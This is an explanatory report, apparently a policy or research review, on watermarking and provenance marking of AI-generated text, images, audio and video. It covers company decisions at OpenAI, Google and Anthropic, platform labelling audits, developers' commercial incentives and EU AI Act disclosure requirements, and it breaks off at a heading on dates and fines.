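Aaronson wrote in 2026 that OpenAI's leaders had decided against deploying the watermark because they were "worried mostly about risks to the product", by which Aaronson meant that customers might dislike watermarking and move to a competitor that didn't do it. Aaronson was well placed to know, having worked on the project at OpenAI, but had also invented the scheme and wanted the company to use it. The Journal's account supports Aaronson's. According to Futurism, the Journal reported that the user survey had "loomed large" over later discussions.

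OpenAI's August update does not mention customers leaving. The company published it after the Journal's article, so it isn't clear from the update which reasons had mattered most in the previous two years. But OpenAI had given some of them before the article. In the account that the Partnership on AI published in March 2024, OpenAI said that people could evade watermarks fairly easily and that provenance tools could create false confidence, although it was mainly discussing images.

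The commercial and ethical reasons also overlap. A non-native speaker who fears an unfair accusation might suffer from the stigma and might also stop using ChatGPT. Concern for that person and concern for revenue would both have led OpenAI to withhold the watermark, so the survey can't be used to tell the two motives apart.

Google was already marking Gemini's text by the time of the June 2024 meeting, which weakened the commercial argument against releasing OpenAI's watermark, since users could no longer avoid watermarks by switching to Gemini. Willison argued that watermarking was both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, because a determined cheat could use a model without a watermark. Other rivals still offered such models, and that may have been enough to keep OpenAI cautious.

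The public knows the surveys and internal documents only through the Journal's reporting, so outsiders can't check how OpenAI worded its questions, how many users answered, or how much weight its leaders gave the results. The evidence supports the conclusion that fear of losing customers played a large part, but not that OpenAI's other reasons were insincere.

On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in the EU (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents the decision as a response to the EU AI Act and still calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. The law had removed much of the commercial difficulty within the EU, because competitors there had to mark their text too. OpenAI left ChatGPT's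 text unmarked elsewhere, perhaps because it still doubted that the watermark was worth having, or perhaps because it still worried about its customers.

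## Why were images, audio and video marked before text?

Companies marked images, audio and video first mainly because these have more room for a hidden signal and because deepfakes looked more dangerous than AI-written text. Media files can also carry Content Credentials, which text loses when someone copies it. But these reasons explain a delay of months better than a delay of years. Google launched its image watermark in August 2023 and was marking Gemini's text nine months later. OpenAI took more than two and a half years after first marking images to watermark ChatGPT's text, and the fear of losing customers probably accounts for much of that gap.

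### More room for a hidden signal

Images have more room for a watermark than text does. A 256 by 256 pixel image has over 65,000 places to hide part of one, as *REMARK-LLM* (2023) points out, while the longest text GPT-4 could generate at the time was about 8,200 tokens. The gap is usually wider in practice, because most images are larger and most texts are shorter. A 1,000-word essay has roughly 1,300 tokens, and at many of those positions only one word is plausible.

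Changes to an image are also easier to hide. Nobody notices a slightly darker pixel, but a different word can change what a sentence means. According to the survey *SoK* (2024), images, audio and video tend to have high entropy, which leaves room for a message such as the version of the model that made them. Practical text watermarks typically hold no more than a few bits, and one bit is only enough to answer a yes-or-no question.

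Google can add its image watermark after the image is finished. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that makes imperceptible changes to the image and a decoder that looks for them. Because the encoder needs only the image, it works with any company's model. A text watermark like SynthID-Text has to be added during generation because it influences the choice of each word.

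The image watermark also seems to survive editing much better. Rijo reports that when Google tested the version it offers to partners, it detected 99.72% of watermarked images under the harshest alterations, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In OpenAI's tests of textGrain, the detection rate fell to 17% when a quarter of the words changed, even though the tests allowed a false-positive rate ten times as high. Each company tested its own product, and altering pixels isn't directly comparable with changing words, but the difference is large. If 2% of images carried the mark, Google's figures imply that 95% of flagged images would actually carry it, compared with 58% of flagged texts for textGrain in Spanish.

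### Which harms seemed more urgent?

In August 2024 OpenAI said it had put audio and visual content first because people widely considered it the greater risk, given what its models could do at the time. In its case study for the Partnership on AI, it listed visual misinformation, sexual content involving minors, and hateful imagery as the dangers of photorealistic images. A fake photograph can pass as evidence that something happened, or place a real person in a scene that never took place. A false article can also mislead people, but anyone could already write one, and readers have less reason to treat it as proof.

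The US government also asked for marks on media but not on text. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out in full the voluntary commitments that OpenAI, Google and other companies made in July 2023. In the fifth, the companies promised to help users recognise AI-generated "audio or visual content" by developing watermarks, provenance data or both, along with tools for checking whether their own systems had made a particular item. The mark had to identify the service or model but not the user. The commitment does not mention text, although some press coverage of it, such as DW's *AI*, included text.

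Even for media, the promise covered only models more powerful than existing ones, such as DALL·E 2 for images, and only systems that a company introduced after its watermark was ready. It set no deadline for finishing the watermark. It also excluded the default voices of AI assistants and content that people can easily tell from reality.

OpenAI began serious discussions about marking images in early 2023, before the commitments, but the commitments probably affected its priorities. One of its stated goals was to match or exceed what other companies had committed to, and they had made no such commitment on text.

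### From a classifier to a public checking tool

OpenAI considered metadata, watermarks and a classifier for identifying its images, and at first chose the classifier because it thought people could evade the other two too easily. In October 2023 it announced a classifier for DALL·E 3 that was over 99% accurate on unmodified images in early internal tests. It planned to offer the tool only to trusted testers, because it had learned from its text classifier that users might ignore a tool's limitations. The drawback was that the public could not use it to check images.

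By early 2024 OpenAI was also adding Content Credentials to DALL·E 3 images. It still acknowledged that people could remove the credentials, but argued that they were hard to fake and that people would come to expect them. This approach depended on other companies adding credentials too, since a missing credential looks suspicious only when most files have one.

In May 2024 OpenAI opened applications for the image classifier to research labs and research-oriented journalism nonprofits. The published rates again came from internal tests, in which the classifier flagged about 98% of DALL·E 3 images, 5–10% of other companies' AI images and below 0.5% of images not made by AI. If a fact-checker had 1,000 suspicious images, with 100 from DALL·E 3, 400 from other companies' models and 500 from cameras, the classifier would flag about 98 of the DALL·E 3 images, 20 to 40 of the other AI images and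 at most two or three of the camera images. Of the flagged images, 70% to 81% would be from DALL·E 3 and about 98% would be AI-generated.

OpenAI announced that month that it had also watermarked audio from Voice Engine, its custom-voice model, which only a limited group could use. Videos from its Sora app, released later, on 30 September 2025, carried a visible logo and invisible Content Credentials. Within a week, guides to removing the logo appeared on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025).

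OpenAI also let some users get Sora videos without all the usual marks. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that "pro" subscribers could download some videos without the logo, and that the version for software developers added neither the logo nor Content Credentials. OpenAI put a hidden mark in Sora videos too, but kept the detector for its own staff, so outsiders had to rely on the logo and Content Credentials, the two marks that were easiest to lose.

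In May 2026 OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API, and previewed a web page where anyone could check an image for either kind of mark. On 31 July it extended the watermark and the checks to audio, and let developers run the checks from their own software. Unlike the 2024 classifier, which judged images by their appearance, the tool looks for marks, so OpenAI presumably doesn't have to retrain it for every new image model. The tool also accepts PDFs, but OpenAI does not list video among the supported formats.

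### Why use a competitor's watermark?

OpenAI had already used watermarks in Voice Engine and Sora, so it could presumably have built its own for images. Its main stated reason for using Google's SynthID was that a watermark can outlast metadata. That is a good reason to add a watermark, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI chose Google's.

OpenAI also described SynthID as "cross-platform", which is probably the better explanation. If several companies use the same watermark, a journalist can test a suspicious picture once instead of visiting each company's website. For the first few months, until October, this wasn't possible because OpenAI's website recognised only the SynthID marks in OpenAI's content, and Gemini only those in Google's, as Simons noted.

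Google's method also had fewer drawbacks for images than for text. Gowal and colleagues point out that a watermark added after generation can affect quality but cannot make a model's output less varied. The concern about variety that led OpenAI to build textGrain therefore doesn't apply to images marked this way.

The arrangement also suited Google. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*, this was the first time a major rival had put SynthID into its output, and it greatly increased the range of images that a SynthID detector could recognise. But OpenAI now depends on a competitor's technology, and a weakness in SynthID could affect both companies' images.

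### What "no signal" means

If OpenAI's tool finds neither a watermark nor a credential, it reports no conclusion about whether OpenAI's products made the file. The file may have lost its marks. OpenAI adds that some of its content never had any, either because it predates the marking or because the marking doesn't cover the product, model or file type.

Suppose someone checks 1,000 images, of which 200 came from OpenAI, 300 from other AI companies and 500 from cameras. If the tool finds a signal in 150 of OpenAI's images and in no others, 350 (41%) of the 850 images without a signal would be AI-generated. A user who took "no signal" to mean "real" would be wrong about all 350. A user who concluded only that OpenAI didn't make the images would still be wrong about 50.

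This caution matches OpenAI's 2024 warning about false confidence. OpenAI also says that a positive result shows that its tools generated or exported the file, but not that the content is accurate or unedited, or who made it. A real photograph that someone cleaned up with ChatGPT could therefore test positive.

### Google opens its detector

Google took nearly 17 months to open its SynthID Detector to everyone. When it launched the portal on 20 May 2025, it let in a first group of testers and invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waiting list. The portal could highlight the parts of a file most likely to carry a watermark, which helps when someone has used AI to alter only part of a picture. Nvidia had already begun watermarking videos from its Cosmos model with SynthID.

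Before the portal opened, the public could already check images in Google's Gemini app from November 2025 and videos from December. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the company tested the portal with journalists and media professionals and collected their feedback before opening it on 7 October 2026. The portal reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. InfoQ (2026) reported in May that the voice company ElevenLabs had also adopted SynthID, but Google does not name it as a partner for the portal.

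The portal requires a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and Google told Simons there was no other way to log in. According to Rijo, Google deletes each uploaded file once it returns the result, but keeps a digital fingerprint of it for 24 hours.

Few people check whether what they see is AI-generated. By May 2026 Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, and people had used the checks in the Gemini app 50 million times. That is about one check for every 2,000 marked items, and some of those checks were probably of unmarked files. Google now counts a million requests a day, but a person has to suspect a file before uploading it.

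### Two reversals

Social media platforms can read the marks themselves and show a label, so that people don't have to check each file. Meta began doing this in May 2024, putting "Made with AI" on posts whose files contained standard signals of AI use. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* cites tests in which removing a "tiny speck" with Photoshop's generative fill triggered the label.

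Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" on 1 July 2024. In a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024), it explained that retouching tools had added the same signals to photographs with only minor AI edits. The signals were correct, because the photographers had used AI tools, but Meta had mistakenly treated any use of AI as if AI had made the whole picture.

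"AI info" is less likely to be false, but viewers learn less from it unless they click for details. PetaPixel objected that the change would still be harder on photographers who used Photoshop than on people who generated entire images, presumably because some image generators added no signals. A Content Credential can record separately that a camera took a picture and that an AI tool later edited it, but a two-word label leaves out most of that history.

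Nikon's reversal had a different cause, a flaw that allowed someone to obtain a genuine Nikon signature on an image that should not have received one. Nikon (2025) announced on 27 August 2025 that its Z6III camera would support the Nikon Authenticity Service, which uses C2PA credentials to record where a photograph came from. Eight days later the company confirmed a technical problem, and then suspended the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) credits the photographer Adam Horshack with discovering the flaw.

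Nikon stopped issuing certificates and said it would revoke all those it had already issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Honest photographers presumably lost the backing for their pictures too, but while the flaw existed, viewers couldn't tell an honest signature from a fraudulent one.

The case also weakens OpenAI's argument that signed metadata has no false positives, because images that should not have been signed carried genuine signatures. Another manufacturer, Canon, still introduced a C2PA system for news organisations in May 2026, which issues certificates and adds trusted timestamps to pictures from two of its cameras (Canon, 2026).

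### Do platforms keep and show the marks?

In tests in 2025 and 2026, platforms often removed Content Credentials and left many AI-generated posts unlabelled. In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a Content Credential, and posted it to eight social platforms. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real. Its disclosure, "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to click to see.

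A larger test the same month had similar results. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, put 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

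Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

Some of the failures began with the developers. Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai site, although it helps run C2PA. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Meta used a different metadata field to record that AI had made an image. Instagram recognised the field in some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's Content Credentials but not Google's, although both companies followed the same standard.

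*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test and covers the most AI tools. The researchers uploaded content from ten popular tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Although the files carried standard provenance signals, the platforms labelled only 61% of them and commonly removed the signals after upload. That rate is higher than Indicator found, but the tests used different tools and platforms, so the difference doesn't show how much labelling has improved. The researchers also found that platforms now apply a larger share of the labels themselves, whereas in several earlier audits most labels came from the people who posted the content.

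Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts, many of them on sensitive subjects such as elections, and had experts examine 500. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the posts that the experts identified as deepfakes, and the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The 33% figure doesn't directly measure how well platforms read marks, because the experts counted realistic fakes made by any method, including conventional computer graphics and game footage, and some of the AI-generated ones may never have carried a mark.

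A platform that shows no label may still have detected the content's C2PA data. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read this data and sometimes use it internally without showing it to users. That may help a platform's moderators, but it doesn't help users decide whether to believe a video.

### Why marking alone achieves little

A viewer sees a label only if the developer marks the content, the mark survives the upload, and the platform reads the mark and displays a label. If developers marked 80% of AI-generated videos and platforms labelled 61% of the marked ones, viewers would see labels on about 49% of all AI-generated videos. That figure would rise to 61% if developers marked every video, or to 80% if platforms instead labelled every marked video.

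When a platform deletes a video's metadata, viewers can no longer check it. A watermark may remain, but a viewer would have to save the video, find the right detector and upload the file. Most people scrolling through short videos won't do this unless they already doubt the video.

Labelling only some AI-generated content can also do harm. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research suggesting that labels help people recognise such content, but can make them more likely to believe misleading content that has no label. A well-made deepfake without a label could therefore be more convincing on a platform that labels half of all AI videos than on one that labels none.

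*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that deceivers will be tempted to remove credentials as long as viewers don't find a missing one suspicious. But viewers could reasonably be suspicious only if cameras and editing programs attached credentials to authentic content too, and most websites preserved them. At present a missing credential is normal, partly because platforms remove so many.

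Combining watermarks with metadata could help platforms recover some of the history that is lost when metadata is removed. Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes watermarks that contain a pointer to the full Content Credential, so a platform can still find it. Gowal and colleagues put so much effort into making detection fast because they expect automated systems eventually to check most content shared on the web for watermarks. But platforms may be reluctant to show everything they find, since some studies have found that people engage less with posts labelled as AI.

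## What do developers gain and lose commercially by marking their output?

The main commercial risk of marking is that customers who don't want others to know they used AI will move to a rival that doesn't mark its output. Adding a watermark costs little, but many of the benefits come slowly or depend on other developers marking too. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for the others, and a law that binds all of them removes much of that reason. The size of the risk is unclear. Some people cancelled their Claude subscriptions over its watermark in August 2026, but there is no evidence that many did.

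### What marking costs

According to MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?*, watermarks turn AI from a "hidden superpower" into a potential liability for most casual users, because a marked text can suggest that the sender made little effort. In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick has no sympathy for people upset that they can no longer cheat, but he expects people hostile to all AI use to accuse those who use it reasonably, for example to review and edit their own writing. The developer loses the same subscription fee whether or not the user who leaves was cheating. Keeping the detector private reduces the risk that users will leave.

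Business customers may dislike marks too. A communications team that has Claude translate or tidy a press release could end up with an AI watermark on something people wrote, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). *From Forensics to Ecosystems* predicts instead that companies will welcome watermarks as a way to measure how much their staff use the AI tools the company pays for, and that only the staff will object. Both could be right about different documents. But an employer can presumably see usage in its bills already, so a watermark adds little inside the company, while a marked press release goes to journalists who may think less of it. OpenAI left text watermarks off by default for its API customers, which suggests it expected at least some of them not to want marks.

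Watermarking adds little to the time or expense of generating text. Sander and colleagues found that TextSeal added at most 0.3% to the time a model spends sampling tokens, and Anthropic says that watermarked text needs no extra tokens and costs the same to serve. Running a detector takes more work. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) points out that a developer that restricts access to its detector needs secure systems to manage its keys, detection thresholds and list of approved users. Making the detector public avoids some of this work but makes it easier for people to learn how to evade or imitate the mark. Developers also have to explain watermarking to customers. Anthropic's announcement answered more than a dozen questions, including one about who owns a watermarked text, which the watermark does not change.

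A developer that offers a detector also takes on blame for its mistakes. It sets the threshold, decides who may run checks, and would have to settle disputes about the results. Nemecek and colleagues noted in 2026 that a person whose writing the detector wrongly attributes to the model can challenge the finding only through the developer. But leaving text unmarked doesn't completely protect a developer from suspicion. In 2025 people found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI said were a by-product of training.

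### What marking brings in

For a company that sells in the EU, the clearest gain is legal. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) notes that fines for breaking the AI Act's transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover. According to the European Commission, companies that sign the EU Code can rely on its measures to show that they comply. Companies that choose other methods must show that these are adequate, and market surveillance authorities in different countries will judge them separately.

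A developer can also use its watermark privately to filter its training data. AI companies train models partly on text from the web, which now includes a lot of AI output, and models can get worse when they learn from that output, a problem called model collapse. With the watermark's key, a developer can find and remove its own model's writing before training. Other companies' output would remain unless they shared their keys or detectors.

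A watermark can also help a developer catch competitors that copy its model through distillation, which is training a new model on the original's answers. Sander and colleagues call TextSeal "radioactive" because a model trained on watermarked text picks up a trace of the watermark, which they detected in their own experiments. This could be valuable to a company that has spent heavily on a model and finds a rival offering something similar for less. Neither use requires outsiders to have a detector, so a developer that wanted only these benefits would mark all its output and keep the detector to itself.

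*From Forensics to Ecosystems* raises the more worrying possibility that developers might adopt watermarks for the economic value of surveillance. A developer could surveil users by giving each account its own mark, though this is more realistic for video and images than for text. Anthropic and OpenAI deny doing this with text, and a company that did it secretly would risk losing far more customers if they found out.

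The gain in public trust is less certain. In a 2025 paper, Nemecek and colleagues argued that companies can improve their reputation with little effort by announcing a watermark without publishing details or letting anyone verify it. Anthropic's experience the next year suggests that this doesn't always work. Users responded with suspicion, which Nemecek and colleagues attributed in a 2026 paper to nobody outside the company being able to check its assurances. Anthropic could let outsiders compare quality by releasing samples that Claude generated with and without the watermark, and producing them would take little more than changing a setting.

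Developers that mark their output early may also gain influence over the standard that others have to follow. Google has already gained some because OpenAI uses its SynthID watermark. Companies that sign the EU Code join taskforces that share practices and work on how to implement marking and labelling.

### A game with two developers

A game shows why developers might fail to mark their output even if they would all be better off if everyone did. Suppose developers A and B sell similar chatbots. Marking is worth 1 to a developer whatever its rival does, because it helps the developer keep its training data clean and trace copies. It is worth another 1 if the rival marks too, because the public can then check output from both companies and trusts them more. But if only one developer marks, it loses users worth 4 to the other.

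The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's first and B's second. They do not come from data on any company.

| | B marks | B doesn't mark |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks** | 2, 2 | −3, 4 |
| **A doesn't mark** | 4, −3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to mark their output. If B marks, A gets 2 by marking and 4 by not marking. If B doesn't mark, A gets −3 by marking and 0 by not marking. A therefore does better by not marking, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. As a result, both get 0, although each would get 2 if they both marked. A promise to mark doesn't solve the problem, because a company that breaks it while the other keeps it gets 4 instead of 2.

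Now suppose a law imposes a penalty worth 5 on any developer that doesn't mark. If B marks, A gets 2 by marking and −1 by not marking. If B doesn't mark, A gets −3 by marking and −5 by not marking. Marking is now the better choice in both cases, so both developers mark and each gets 2.

The penalty must be larger than 3, the loss from marking alone, to make each developer mark whatever the other does. With a penalty between 2 and 3, each developer would mark only if it expected the other to, so both might still wait. A developer will also consider how likely it is to be penalized. If regulators caught only one in ten developers that broke the rule, the penalty would have to be larger than 30.

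The law also has to cover both companies. If it applies to A but not B, A will still mark its output to avoid the penalty but will lose users to B. A company operating in several regions can limit this loss by marking only where the law requires it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's text.

### When the game doesn't apply

The result depends heavily on how many users switch. If a developer that marked alone lost users worth less than 1, it would still gain overall, so no law would be needed. If the loss were between 1 and 2, each developer would want to mark as long as the other did, so a joint public promise could be enough. Each developer would have a reason to break that promise only if the loss were above 2.

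The number of users a developer loses by watermarking its output may depend as much on publicity as on the watermark itself. Google had marked Gemini's text since May 2024, but Masnick pointed out that people became upset only when Anthropic did something similar in 2026.

Coordination should be easier because there are only a few large developers. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* notes that persuading just a few major providers would put watermarks on a significant share of all AI-generated content. These companies also choose whether to mark again with every new model and can see what their rivals do, so one could stop marking if the others didn't follow. The game above leaves this out because each developer chooses only once.

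The game may also be wrong in the opposite direction, because it assumes that every user one developer loses goes to its rival. Some people might instead use AI less if every company marked its output. A student who wants an essay to pass as unaided work, for example, gets no benefit from a chatbot that marks its output, whichever company runs it. If each developer lost more than 2 from this drop in use, they would all prefer that no company marked its output and would share a reason to oppose the law.

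Watermarking could also leave society better or worse off. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) presents an economic model of workers who submit work made with AI. In it, a perfect watermark has the same effect as a tax on AI use so high that nobody would pay it, provided that workers can't sell their output to one another. Whether people benefit depends on factors such as how much the work itself is worth and how cheap AI is. Detection always works in the model, so its results are an upper limit on what real watermarks could do.

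### Did users leave Claude over its watermark?

In OpenAI's 2023 survey, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a rival didn't. Events in August 2026 partly tested this, because Anthropic had announced a watermark for Claude while ChatGPT's text remained unmarked until October. Switching would have been easy for many people because they already used ChatGPT. In MIDiA Research's survey for the second quarter of 2026, half of all consumers used it, as did 68% of those aged 20 to 24.

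Nemecek and colleagues describe online discussions involving thousands of people within days. Besides complaining about code, some users feared that the watermark secretly identified them. Some called it useless because anyone could remove it, while others called it inescapable. A tool that claimed to remove it received more than 10,000 endorsements on the software-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. The endorsements show that many people disliked the watermark, but not that they would give up a subscription over it, since endorsing a tool is free.

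Business Insider reported on 14 August that some Claude users were cancelling their subscriptions and citing the watermark. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* discussed that report and found no evidence that Anthropic was losing a material number of customers, though it cautioned that it was still early. Anthropic's announcement on 14 August was about future models, so people who had already cancelled were presumably reacting to the news rather than to any change in Claude's writing.

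A month later, InternetUA's *Claude втрачає платних користувачів* (2026) named the watermark as one of the main reasons paying users were dissatisfied. It also listed usage limits, restrictions on outside software agents, slow voice features and the lack of image and video generation, so even an exact count of departures would not show how many the watermark caused.

The available evidence suggests that far fewer people left than OpenAI's survey might have led one to expect. It doesn't show that the survey was wrong, because people who use a chatbot less often may keep paying for it. Claude's customers may also differ from the ChatGPT users who answered the survey in 2023. OpenAI can now measure the effect much better than outsiders can, by comparing how ChatGPT usage changed inside and outside the EU after watermarking began there.

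The reasons people gave also affect how long the loss might last. Users who left because they expected worse code or hidden surveillance might return if independent tests and audits reassured them. Users who want to hide their use of AI have no such reason to return, because Claude becomes less useful to them as the watermark improves.

### Who marked images before the law required it?

Developers' behaviour before August 2026 is another test of the game. For a 2025 paper, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators, well before Article 50(2) took effect. They generated at least two images with each system, looked for metadata and known watermarks, and read the documentation. They found machine-readable marks in 19 systems (38%), although some of these marked only some of their images.

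| Type of system | Number tested | Number with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own apps, using their own models | 10 | 8 |
| Apps that use another developer's model and disclose it | 15 | 6 |
| Open models and apps hosted on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site | 10 | 2 |
| Apps that use other models under their own brand | 15 | 3 |

With its original numbers, the game would predict almost no marks, so it doesn't describe companies that build their own image models. For them, either the loss of users was small or the private benefits were large. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that many of these companies marked images to keep AI content out of their training data or off their own social media platforms. Small app makers that neither train models nor run platforms get neither benefit, which may be why so few of them used marks.

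Visible marks were much rarer. Only nine of the 50 systems put them on images, including two of the ten that used their own models. The researchers think visible marks were rare because of their effect on users, not because of cost or technical difficulty. In five of the nine systems, users could remove the mark by changing a setting or paying for a subscription. Some companies evidently expected customers to pay for images without a visible mark. This supports the game's basic assumption that users can object to marks, but suggests that they object much less when they can't see them.

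The count may have missed marks that companies didn't disclose, and six of the 19 systems relied only on metadata, which is easy to lose. It also covered only images, which few people need to pass off as their own work, whereas students or employees might do that with text.

By August 2026 about 190 organisations had signed the EU Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. This is not a count of AI systems that mark their output, because according to the European Commission, companies that make marking and detection tools can sign the same section as AI providers, and organisations that use generative AI can sign a separate one.

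### Why open-weight developers face different incentives

A developer such as Anthropic runs its model on servers it controls, so it can watermark every response. An open-weight developer publishes the model for others to download. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) points out that whoever runs such a model controls how it chooses words, so they decide whether to use a watermark. The developer can recommend one but can't make sure anyone uses it.

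Rijsbosch and colleagues saw this happen with images. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which developed most of the open models in the study, provided watermarking software with some of their models. But the researchers couldn't find the watermark in images from many of the apps built on those models.

Some researchers are trying to build the watermark into the model. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes only the final layer of a language model, which turns the model's internal calculations into a score for each possible next token. In tests on two models, its watermark was more reliably detectable than earlier built-in watermarks, and it better survived paraphrasing of the text and further training of the model. The researchers also released watermarked versions of four popular open models. To be dependable, though, a built-in watermark must survive all the changes people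 often make to open models before sharing them, including compressing, combining and retraining them.

Open-weight developers would have less to gain, even from a durable watermark. They already let people copy their models, so tracing copies is less valuable to them, although it could still help them enforce a licence. They also can't recall older versions that have no watermark, so if the watermark makes a new version even slightly worse, users can keep the old one or choose another open model.

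The law also puts less pressure on companies that only supply a model, because Article 50(2) applies only to providers of AI systems, such as chatbots and image apps. Model developers may sign the EU Code voluntarily to help the companies that use their models. Free and open-source systems are not exempt, so a small company that builds an app on an unmarked open model has to add marks itself. Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that this burden falls on the wrong companies, because only a few developers make the most advanced image models and they could build in stronger marks than most app makers can add.

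A common legal duty therefore can't fully protect the large closed developers, because users who dislike marks can still switch to an open model whose output is unmarked. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* assumes that people who run their own models will produce only trace amounts of unmarked content. That seems plausible as long as running a model takes effort and the best closed models are better than the open ones. But people don't have to run a model themselves. In the 2025 test, eight of the ten systems on Hugging Face produced images without any detectable mark, and anyone with a web browser could use them.

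## What do disclosure laws require of AI developers?

The EU requires developers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and to provide a way to detect the marks. California requires a free public detector for images, audio and video, but not for text. China puts more emphasis on labels that anyone can see. None of these laws sets a minimum accuracy for a detector.

### Who has to comply in the EU?

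The duty in Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act falls on providers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into use there under their own name. This applies whether or not they charge for it and wherever they are based. A company that doesn't offer its system in the EU may still have to comply if people there use the output, unless that use was incidental or unforeseeable.

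A company that retrains another company's image generator and offers the result under its own name becomes a provider too. A social network that only carries other people's AI-generated posts is not a provider, although the Commission encourages networks to preserve the marks.

Providers must both mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. OpenAI's hidden mark in Sora videos would not have met this requirement by itself, because only OpenAI's staff could check it.

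The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until it does, regulators will presumably start from the Commission's reading.

### The four tests

Article 50(2) requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The guidelines define each term. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies that sign it should check their own tools.

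| Test | Meaning | How signatories check it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | People can use the tools to tell the provider's AI content from other content | Ask whether people can get and understand the results; there is no numerical measure |
| Reliable | The detector identifies unaltered content correctly | Measure error rates on content of different lengths, sizes and subjects |
| Robust | It still works after ordinary editing or a deliberate attack | Use the same measures on altered content |
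| Interoperable | Detection works across different companies' systems | Follow an established metadata standard now, and link watermark detectors by 2 February 2027 |

A provider's tools have to meet the requirements in combination, so one mark's strengths can make up for another's weaknesses. This helps with images, but text in a chat window can carry only a watermark, so no other mark can make up for the watermark's weaknesses.

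The tests apply only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission treats feasibility as an objective question, so a start-up can't excuse itself by saying it has no watermarking experts if a suitable method is on the market. But providers don't have to use methods that are still experimental, and they may weigh the cost of a mark against how much it would help people recognise AI content.

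As better methods become accepted practice, providers have to adopt them. The largest developers probably have some influence over what the law requires of all providers, because the methods they deploy help establish accepted practice.

### Editing, translation and code

Providers don't have to mark output when the AI system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user gave it. The Commission's examples of exempt work include correcting grammar, removing red-eye from a photograph, transcribing a conversation and colouring a black-and-white picture. Providers do have to mark the output when the system summarises a text, replaces a face or rewrites a passage so that its style, structure and meaning change.

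The law also exempts translation, so it doesn't require a watermark on an essay that a student wrote in Polish and had a chatbot translate. This is one of the cases most likely to lead to an unfair accusation. But the law still allows developers to watermark translations. A text watermark applies to everything the model generates, so to use the exemption a developer would have to recognise each translation request and turn the watermark off. It is simpler to mark everything, and then the exemption doesn't protect these students.

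Under the Commission's guidelines, source code needs no mark either, even if it contains comments in ordinary language. The EU Code's rules for providers don't include this exclusion. The Code's first draft, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti generati* (2025), listed software code and very short texts as unsolved problems.

The guidelines also leave out single words and captions, messages that only machines read, and the intermediate reasoning of AI agents. Some internal technical documents are exempt if they stay within a fixed group of professionals. For a car's navigation system, metadata alone may be enough if the output can't leave the car.

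### Dates and fines

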